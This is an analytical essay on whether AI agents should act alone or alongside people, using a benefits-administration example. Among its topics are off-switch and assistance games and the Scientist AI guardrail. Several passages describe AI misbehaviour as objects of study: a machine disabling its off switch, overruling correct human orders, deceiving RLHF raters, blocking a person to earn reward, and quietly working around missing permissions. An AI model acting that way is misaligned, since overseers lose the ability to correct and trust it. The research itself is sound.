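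At RSAC, Dave Aitel of OpenAI applied this reasoning to software. He predicted that within a year people would no longer review individual changes to code, which he called a waste of their time, and said that he does not check the inner workings of his calculator. But a calculator follows fixed rules. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that modern AI learns from examples and improvises, which lets it help with work that requires judgement but makes it less trustworthy than ordinary software when it acts alone. They argue that a tool for automation has to be nearly flawless almost all the time, whereas a tool that assists an expert can be useful despite many faults. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor diagnose patients without making the diagnosis itself.

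Advocates of partnership set too strict a standard for automation. A machine that replaces an official needs only to do better than the official, after accounting for the harm its worst errors cause, and officials are far from perfect. One of their examples, an AI-powered vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations, also dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

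A better reply is that, even though the machine is more accurate overall, the official only has to beat it on the few claims out of 100 that she overrides. Having phoned the family, she may have information about those claims that the machine lacks, so *q* can be well above one half. Trials that compare AI alone with a person and AI together can measure how often people manage this. The argument from quality also doesn't apply to the hardship fund, where there is no right answer.

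### Machines that act on reasons

An official who chooses between the two families is supposed to have a conscience as well as information. Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a machine could be ethical in its own right, and that autonomy would make it so.

Hooker first defines action as behaviour that has two explanations, a physical one in terms of nerves or circuits and another in terms of the reasons for it. Chemistry and biology fully explain a mosquito's bite, and it would be unreasonable to credit the mosquito with a plan. When someone holds his breath to stop the hiccups, his nerves explain it, but so does his belief that it might work. Hooker imagines a household robot that has left the dishes unwashed. Asked why, it replies that its mechanic found rust in its joints and told it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely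 talk with the robot in this way, it is rational to regard the robot as an agent, even if the owner could predict everything it does from its program.

The next step, taken from Kant, is that a reason that justifies an act for one person justifies it for anyone who has that reason. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient must therefore accept that everyone may lie when it is convenient. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies, and hers would fail. Hooker concludes that because her reasoning contradicts itself, it cannot explain her behaviour, and so the lie was never an action. On this view, all true actions are ethical, and so is a machine that truly acts. Hooker infers that such machines would not seize power, because that would violate the autonomy of others, and that they would consent to being shut down for repairs.

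Hooker also concludes that owners may not lie to an autonomous robot for convenience or throw it away because they want a new one. If the robot wrecks the furniture between chores, Hooker would let them install a fix that prevents only that behavior.

Hooker's conclusion follows from his definition of autonomy. If an advanced machine does something terrible, he can say that it was not truly autonomous, but that doesn't help the people who built it believing that it was. They need a way to find out in advance whether a machine acts on coherent reasons. Hooker recognises that people must be able to discern a machine's reasons, and thinks they can learn to read machines as they learn to read each other. In 2018 a machine that could discuss its reasons was a thought experiment. Language models can now generate reasons for almost anything, but, as with white-box agents, those reasons may not have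 produced the behaviour.

Hooker also uses "autonomy" differently from Feng and colleagues, who mean independence from the user. A robot that consulted its owner before every task could be fully autonomous in Hooker's sense, as long as it had coherent reasons for asking. A program that deletes files all night without supervision would not be autonomous, because it has no coherent reasons for what it does. His argument therefore gives less support to standalone agents than its title suggests. He says that autonomous machines are the best kind, but that he is not urging anyone to build them.

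Even a machine that met Hooker's standard might not know what to do in a hard decision. Hooker writes that ethics places "fairly modest constraints on behavior", because it requires only that reasons be coherent. A policy of helping the family about to lose its home and a policy of helping the family with the sick child both pass the test. The result can also depend on how someone describes the purpose of an action. Critics of Kantian machines object that they could not lie to protect a refugee. Hooker replies that such a lie passes his test because its purpose is to withhold information, which the authorities would still lack if everyone lied and they believed nobody. But if the purpose is to send the police to the wrong house, the same lie fails.

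In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue that autonomous moral agents have to do their own moral thinking, because nobody can trace their actions back to a developer, maker or user. The term comes from the ethicist Wendell Wallach and covers any machine with enough autonomy that it needs to weigh the morality of its possible actions. Berberich and Diepold don't want to program these machines with rules, because practical wisdom, according to Aristotle, concerns particular situations, which people learn about from experience.

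Berberich and Diepold's machine would acquire virtues by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour through trial and error to earn more reward. The moral reward would come from people's reactions, the machine's own reflection on its actions, and the example of people whom others consider good. Berberich and Diepold believe that a machine with the virtues of temperance and friendship towards humans would not want to improve itself without limit, and so would not escape human control.

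This proposal keeps the partner view's idea that people teach the machine, but drops the idea that they take over from it. Its weak point is the test of success. Berberich and Diepold would count a machine as moral if someone dealing with it could not distinguish its moral behaviour from a person's. But people often behave badly, and someone who chats with a machine for an hour can't see how it acts when unobserved. The premise about tracing is also doubtful. Hooker, who is more optimistic about machine ethics, thinks it may still make sense to hold designers legally liable for what their machines do, even if they took every precaution.

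A machine may not need morality to treat people decently. For example, software can follow HMRC's new rule of checking with the parents first without having any virtues. The case for moral machines is strongest in situations that no one can write rules for in advance, which include many hard decisions. But those are also the situations where it is hardest to check whether the machine has learned the right thing.

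### Cheaper, and perhaps inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that the choice between partner and standalone agent is an illusion. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work and drew fierce criticism online when it announced this goal in April 2025 (Dyos, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, 2025). Their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they also offer a historical argument.

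Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions arrive when the things they depend on are ready, regardless of who is working on them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, separated for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency and tax officials. Countries can refuse a technology that has a good substitute, such as nuclear power, or one whose benefits would take decades to arrive, such as human cloning. They did not give up nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Barnett and colleagues put AI that replaces workers in the same class as nuclear weapons, because any nation without it would fall far behind.

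Barnett and colleagues argue that replacing workers achieves more than assisting them, using the example of cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the cleaner's pace limits the work, as Amdahl's law predicts. Robots that clean without a person avoid this limit, because a factory can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues also think full automation is desirable, mainly because automated research could produce cures and inventions much sooner. They accept that AI will assist people in the short run because its abilities are limited.

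The history supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. When two people invent something independently at about the same time, it suggests that someone would have invented it anyway, but it is little evidence of how societies would use it. One of their examples is the jet engine, which Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built in the 1930s. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) uses the same example to make nearly the opposite point. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers over far greater distances, but demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

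Competitive pressure also varies. A cleaning company that refuses robots may go bankrupt, but HMRC has no rival that could take over Child Benefit by processing claims more cheaply. HMRC has budgets to meet, but it can still decide to pay officials to take a second look.

Brynjolfsson's main argument is that people lose power when machines replace them. When machines help people do things they could not do before, employers still need those people, who can insist on a share of the gains. If machines replace them instead, the gains go to whoever owns the machines. A government could redistribute the money, but the recipients could not stop a later government from taking it away. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a human. He compares it with free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners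 would compensate the losers, though he says the winners mostly did not.

Brynjolfsson also doubts that most of the value comes from automation. Suppose that Daedalus, the legendary Greek inventor, had built machines that did all the work of his time. The Greeks would have had unlimited pots, tunics and bloodletting for the sick, but a standard of living nowhere near today's. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, not from cheaper versions of old ones. Brynjolfsson thinks people choose automation too often because the incentives are skewed. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to reorganise a business. US tax law favours machines, since a firm that makes a billion dollars with a thousand employees generates payroll and income taxes that a firm without employees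 does not.

Only one of Brynjolfsson's two arguments depends on what machines cannot do. His Daedalus example assumes that people will do the inventing, while Barnett and colleagues expect machines to do that too. He also cited his own earlier finding that machine learning could not do every task in any of 950 occupations, but that describes the AI of 2018. His argument about power becomes more pressing as machines improve, and it gives a reason for partnership even if people add nothing to the quality of a decision. But that reason concerns workers as a group, so HMRC could not use it to decide which claims to show to an official.

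Acemoglu and colleagues agree that the market builds too little AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. They blame companies' incentives and an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that exceed all human abilities. Their nine directions for policy include changes to the tax code, stronger antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. They also use two imagined tools for aircraft mechanics to show that keeping a person in the job is not enough to make that person's skills more valuable. One tool makes repairs so easy that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do them by following orders. Only the other makes a mechanic's training worth more, because it suggests tests and helps her learn while leaving the judgement to her.

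The distinction may be hard to apply outside such examples. The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for more equal incomes but complains that he still doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" is after reading the paper. Unger and Narayanan would rather change AI's direction from below, through markets. None of these economists proves that steering AI will work, but they do show that taxes and business habits influence how much companies automate, which would mean that physics and competition have not already determined the outcome.

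### What people do with AI now

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes the most detailed public figures on how far AI automates work. It classifies conversations as automated when the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented when the user learns, checks work or develops it together with Claude. In January 2026, it reported that 52 per cent of conversations on its website Claude.ai in November 2025 were augmented and 45 per cent were automated (Anthropic, 2026). In its previous report, automated conversations had been slightly more common. By February 2026 the augmented share was 53 per cent, according to the trade site PPC Land.

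These figures leave out much of the work that agents do. Businesses also connect Claude directly to their own software, where most use was automated in Anthropic's November data. The automated share had fallen sharply by February, but *Learning curves*, the March report by Anthropic (2026), still found this work far more likely than website conversations to consist of plain instructions with less need for a person. Coding was also moving from the website to these more automated channels. The share of assisted conversations on the website can therefore rise while companies automate more work elsewhere.

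Workers describe their use of AI as more collaborative than the logs suggest. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals, of whom 65 per cent said that AI mainly assisted them and 35 per cent that it mainly automated tasks. Anthropic's latest usage logs at the time showed AI augmenting 47 per cent of tasks and automating 49 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the interviewees may differ from its usual users, use other companies' AI for other tasks, revise Claude's output after the conversation ends, or see their own use as more collaborative than it is. The figures also differ because the interviews count workers and the logs count tasks. If every worker collaborated with AI on 55 per cent of tasks and automated the rest, all of them could truthfully say that it mainly assisted them.

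For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their tasks entirely on its own than Claude was observed doing in their occupations. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents were regular users, and 30 per cent of them worked in computing or mathematics, against 4 per cent of US workers, so they are a poor guide to the workforce as a whole.

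The June report shows that Claude's autonomy varied by product, though it gives no overall split between automation and assistance. Half of the chat conversations that produced a blog post or article had at least 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the typical session that produced a blog post had one human instruction. On a five-point scale, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat, and a gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy depends on design as well as ability.

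It is less clear whether people delegate more as they gain experience. In February, those who had used Claude for at least six months gave fewer plain instructions than newer users, did more of the work jointly and succeeded more often. They may have learned that collaboration works, or they may be the kind of people who adopt a tool early and stay with it. The June survey found that people who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Both results are consistent with Barnett and colleagues' expectation of a period of assistance before full automation. The figures show that this period was not over in February 2026, at least on the website.

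### Where the case is strongest

The case for a standalone agent is most convincing for tasks that are frequent, fast, easy to check and reversible. When a task is frequent, there are enough results to tell whether the machine does better than people. When it is fast, a person could not keep up. If decisions are easy to check, an agency can find errors by sampling, without an official in every decision, and if they are reversible, the errors it finds do little lasting harm. Blocking a suspicious login has all four features, as long as the customer can quickly get back in.

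HMRC's scheme contained tasks of both kinds. Comparing millions of travel records is frequent, fast and easy to check by sampling. Stopping a family's payments may not be fully reversible, because even if HMRC later pays the arrears, the family may have missed the rent in the meantime. An agent could reasonably do the comparison alone without having the authority to stop payments.

Many advocates of autonomy set similar limits. Khalfan removes people only where PayPal is certain of the threat, and Jason Clinton, who helps run security at Anthropic, told the RSAC audience that autonomy is also risk and that each organisation must decide how much risk to accept. Hooker wants safeguards even for machines built to be ethical, because some of them, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels". Mechanize is the least willing to accept such limits. It acknowledges in *How to fully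 automate software engineering* that most programming jobs will not vanish as soon as AI writes most of the code, but its goal is still a fully automated economy, and Barnett and colleagues expect machines to take over virtually every human job eventually.

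## Designs in between: AI that asks, advises or hands decisions back

An agent may be allowed to compare travel records on its own but required to leave payments to officials. HMRC could enforce that limit by denying it access to the payment system. Such limits are harder to enforce when an agent has many tools and a loosely worded task, so some researchers want to give the agent itself a reason to stop. One proposal is to leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask them. Another is to build a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. Companies that sell AI models also write rules about when a model should ask or stop.

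### Assistance games

Developers often give a machine a fixed goal, such as reducing payments to families who have left the country. If the machine pursues only this goal, an official who interrupts it is an obstacle. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which the machine's goal is instead to get a person what she wants, but it isn't told what that is.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game for two players who receive the same reward *R* at every step. The reward depends on the situation *s*, the person's action *h*, the machine's action *m* and the person's goal θ, which only she knows. Together the players try to maximise

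E[ Σ γ^(*t*−1) × *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; θ) ]

This is the total reward they can expect over all steps *t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The machine never observes θ, so it has to learn about θ from what the person does. If an official restores a payment that the machine stopped, her correction is evidence about her goal, and the machine has a reason to accept the correction and treat similar claims differently. It also has a reason to ask her a question if the answer might change what it does next.

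Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can be fooled, so RLHF may reward a model for deceiving them. They also tend to rate one answer at a time, which discourages a model from replying with a question. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, so the machine gains nothing by merely winning her approval.

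Two of the model's assumptions matter for hard decisions. The first is that the person knows her goal from the start, which rules out cases like Willa's. The second is that the game has only one person in it. If that person is an HMRC official, a family's interests count only as far as the official cares about them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very short assistance game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. There is an old argument that it would not, whatever its goal, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

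Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Only the person knows which value is correct. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Waiting for a person who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth 4 more because the person prevents a loss of 20 that would otherwise happen one time in five. A machine designed to pursue her goals therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine in this game never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person. It gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

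Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This exceeds 4 only if *e* is below one third. If interrupting her also subtracts 1, waiting is worth 7 − 12*e*, which exceeds 4 only if she errs less than a quarter of the time.

Consulting a person can be worthwhile even when she is less accurate than the machine. A machine that always acts is right 80 per cent of the time, but if asking has no drawback, it should still consult someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, because the bad outcome does twice as much harm as the good one does good. The earlier formula for an official's overrides counted every error equally, so using it would have ruled out consulting this person.

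The machine has less reason to wait as it grows more confident. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.98, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting for a faultless person is worth 9.8, so asking is no longer worthwhile if it subtracts 1 from the value. Even if asking subtracted nothing, the person would have to err less than 4 per cent of the time for waiting to be better. The calculation uses the machine's own estimate of the probability, so an overconfident machine will stop asking too early.

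Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and this loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that some uncertainty is essential, because a machine with none will not leave its off switch alone if the person is not fully rational.

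A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, and give the probability that the person allows an action worth *U* as

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, she wrongly blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12 per cent of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. This describes carelessness well, since people pay more attention when a mistake would be expensive. It describes hard decisions badly. Daphne, the cardiologist, had a great deal at stake and still did not understand her patient's symptoms.

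Sometimes the machine should not defer to a person. One of their examples is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, but the toddler doesn't understand it, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

In the game, the machine can learn about the person's goal only by waiting for her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn about her goal from them and then decide for itself. An agent that can read an official's emails has another source of information about what the official wants.

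### When the machine should disobey

In the off-switch game, the person can only say yes or no. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) let her give a series of orders, which the machine can follow or treat as evidence of what she wants. They write that a self-driving car should obey its owner when she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not obey a child who switches to manual driving by accident.

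A machine that always obeys carries out mistaken orders too. Milli and colleagues prove that if a person is not perfectly rational, a machine that infers her preferences from her orders can serve her better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

This holds only if the machine has the right model of what she might care about. Suppose a benefits system knows about travel and income but can't represent a medical emergency. If an official tells it to keep paying a family with an unused booking, concerns about travel and income can't explain her order, so the system will treat it as a mistake and overrule her even though she is right. In simulations, machines whose models lacked some of the person's concerns disobeyed too often and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines whose models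 included irrelevant concerns erred towards obedience but still did better than those that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to test whether a machine's model of a person leaves out something the person cares about. The machine obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that order were all it knew about the person. If its model is good, its choice should nearly always match the order, because some set of preferences will explain almost any single order. If the two often differ, the model is probably incomplete and the machine should keep obeying. The researchers conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should favour obedience for now. The test could miss a rare concern, though, since ten ordinary claims may not include one involving a child who had a seizure at departure.

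### When each side knows something the other does not

An official may know why a family missed its flight, while the system has records of 50 similar bookings. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a person and a machine each have information the other lacks, the machine should sometimes act without asking, even if it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational.

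In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new version | −1 | +5 |

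If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the machine runs old code without asking, since a mistake there would do little harm, and asks only about new code, where a mistake would crash the computer. Her answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

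If the machine could tell the person everything it knows, it could always defer to her without losing anything. This is another argument for white-box agents, which reveal their evidence and methods. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a machine that can't tell her everything should defer less often after she learns more, or after it becomes able to send her longer messages.

People want an off switch mainly in case the machine isn't trying to serve them, but all of these games assume that it is. So although the person in the file example is better off when the machine defers less, that doesn't show she can do without an off switch. The theory describes how a well-designed machine would treat its switch, and gives no protection against a machine whose developers failed to give it the right goal.

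### A test with real people

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to work out how to help by watching the person.

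An assistant trained with a standard learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about the person's unknown plan were usually wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. Part of a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search procedure like those in chess programs uses these predictions to test sequences of moves. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179.

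People built the same house several times, alone and with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to correction impressed them most. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others itself.

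This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complex goal from behaviour, but the comparison was somewhat favourable to AssistanceZero. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human helper, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, which is hard to apply in Minecraft. The task was also easy in that a block is either in the right place or not, and the builder knows which. The study did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

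In one of their training experiments, they tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work, but sketch how their approach might be applied to them. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the task was complete. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, as long as the simulated user behaved like a real one. Simulating people realistically was difficult even in Minecraft, where simulated builders that tried to do the task as well as possible predicted people's actions poorly.

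### A scientist with no goals

An assistance game still produces a machine that acts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose a "Scientist AI" that doesn't act. They think an agent becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence, the ability to affect the world and goals of its own. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and very little ability to affect the world.

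The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the evidence and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate how likely a given answer to a question is to be true. Suppose an official asks whether a family with an unused booking still lives in the UK. The system might put the probability that they emigrated at 30 per cent, that they cancelled the trip at 50 per cent, and that they came home through another airport at 20 per cent. It would report a 70 per cent chance that they still live in the UK, give its reasons, and leave the decision about the payment to the official.

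Ordinary language models learn by imitating what people write, and people lie, flatter and protect themselves. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people write what they do. If many people write that a policy works, it would consider whether they say so because it is true or because they want others to believe it. Leong favours imitation for his advisers, but Bengio and colleagues reject it because they fear that a model will learn people's goals along with their knowledge.

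Predictions can also change the outcomes they describe, as when a forecast influences an election. To avoid this, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world.

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using the system as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. HMRC, for example, could set the limit at 5 per cent and have an official review any case where the agent wants to cut off a family and the estimated risk of error is above that limit. But people have to choose the limit and define harm, and they can't decide which of two families should get money from the hardship fund from a probability alone.

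### When advice becomes action

One objection to an AI that only advises is that its advice can settle the decision. If officials stop a payment whenever the system puts the chance of emigration above 90 per cent, the system's estimate and the 90 per cent rule determine the outcome of the claim. This can happen even when people keep the final decision, as with the police in Durham.

Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could build an agent from a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having a program carry out the answers, and feeding the results back in as new evidence. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger, but add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

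The objection shows that advice can be as consequential as action, but a predictor may still be safer than an agent. A system trained to get payments stopped might exaggerate the evidence against a family. An honest predictor has no such incentive, even if officials obey it blindly. But those officials would still act on its mistakes, and people often find it hard to review a machine's advice critically.

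In 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a mathematical case for this kind of honesty, which it summarises in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Training rewards the predictor only for how well its theories explain the evidence, never for what happens as a result of its answers. To cause serious harm on purpose, the predictor would have to coordinate misleading answers to many separate questions. Training does nothing to encourage this and penalises the errors it would require. Under stated assumptions, training is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a predictor that does this.

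The argument covers only hidden goals inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated unintentional errors or larger agents that use the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions, and it is now also researching such agents. In them, separate code that people can audit would take the actions, and a guardrail would withhold any answer whose estimated risk was too high.

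This brings LawZero closer to the designs it set out to replace. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the proposal for not working through the consequences of success. A very accurate predictor would be useful to anyone who wants to build an agent, including people who would leave out the guardrail. On its research page, LawZero also describes training a system to treat instructions as inherently ambiguous. As in an assistance game, the system would treat what someone says as evidence of what they want and allow for the possibility that it has misunderstood.

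### Rules for asking and stopping

Commercial agents already act for people, so their developers have to tell them what to do when an instruction is unclear. OpenAI (2025) does this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 warns that an agent may misunderstand its task or follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. It says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Assistance games lead to much the same approach, since a question is useful only if the answer could change what the machine does.

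In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details without always asking, while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An agent that keeps its mistakes small can ask less often, just as the machine in the file example could run old code without permission.

D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) at Meta set a stricter standard in *ADEPTS*, a set of design principles for agents. They want an agent to clarify and confirm the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Taken literally, this would produce a great many questions, because it ignores the burden of asking. The machine that was 98 per cent sure could still have been wrong, but asking was not worth the loss of 1. D'Oro and colleagues reduce the burden by having the agent learn each user's preferences, so that it can resolve ambiguities without asking. But an agent that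 is confident it has learned a user's preferences may also be less likely to consult her when her situation changes.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is firmer about stopping. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is for developing models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft has asked for comments on it, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

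Suppose HMRC tells an agent to remove duplicate Child Benefit claims, and the agent finds that two separated parents have each claimed for the same child. Under Meta's principle, it should ask which claim to keep, because the answer determines who gets the money. OpenAI's approach would also allow it to set both claims aside, finish the rest and report what it left undone. Under Microsoft's rule, if the agent doesn't have permission to edit one of the records, it has to report that it could not finish, even if it has found another way into the database and is sure that HMRC would approve.

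Microsoft's rule therefore covers a case that the off-switch game leaves open. In the game, a machine defers because deferring has a higher expected value, so a very confident machine has little reason to defer. A fixed rule applies however confident the machine is, but it will sometimes make the agent abandon a useful task when nobody meant the rule to apply. Stopping can also do harm, although the off-switch game gives it a value of 0. If an agent's task is to restore payments that HMRC suspended by mistake, families go without money while the agent waits for an official.

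A model may not follow a written rule. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and how often agents ask in practice is a separate question. Training may even work against the rules. If raters see only the finished work, an agent that stops and reports a missing permission will probably score lower than one that quietly works around it.

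## Does a person working with the AI do better than the AI alone?

In the off-switch game, a machine should wait for a person only if her answers are good enough, and experiments can measure whether real people's answers are. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Helping an official make fewer mistakes doesn't meet this standard if the system would make even fewer alone. In that case, the agency gets worse decisions by keeping her involved. An experiment can detect this only if it also tests the AI alone, and most experiments don't.

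### Why complementarity is hard to get

Suppose a benefits system decides 90 claims in 100 correctly, and an official reviews all of them. She wrongly overrides 10 per cent of its right decisions and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones. She therefore spoils nine good decisions and repairs three bad ones:

90 − 9 + 3 = 84

Together they get 84 claims right, six fewer than the system alone. The official has some idea of where the system fails, since she is three times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. But the system makes nine right decisions for every wrong one, so she still overrules more right decisions than wrong ones.

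If the system is right with probability *a*, and she overrides a share *w* of its right decisions and a share *c* of its wrong ones, the earlier condition that most of her overrides must fix errors becomes

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who can overrule it will do better than the AI alone only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule an error as a good decision. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. If she caught 30 per cent of the errors in that case, she would have to overrule no more than about three good decisions in 1,000.

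The benefit of working together also depends on whether the person and the system make different mistakes. Suppose the system gets 90 claims in 100 right and the official, on her own, gets 80. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only two claims in 100, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 98 right. If she is wrong about every claim the system gets wrong, even someone who always chose the better answer would get only 90 right.

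One experiment shows how far people can fall short of that limit. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the scores below. The last column adds the score from always choosing the better of the person's and the AI's answers, if people's errors were unrelated to the AI's.

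| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People working with the AI came close to the best possible result on the bird task, but on the hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Participants could barely tell a fake review from a real one, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

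### What the experiments find on average

The bird and hotel experiment is one of 106 that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. All were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

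On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23, which statisticians would usually call a small loss. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, combinations performed worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size of 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they performed better, with an effect size of 0.19. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, since only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation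 tasks involve more routine work that a person can hand to the AI, such as filling in the standard parts of a document, while the person supplies the idea.

In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore mostly about people reviewing a machine's answers, which is one form of partner design. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations gained 0.22 on average, but three experiments are too few to show that the gain is real.

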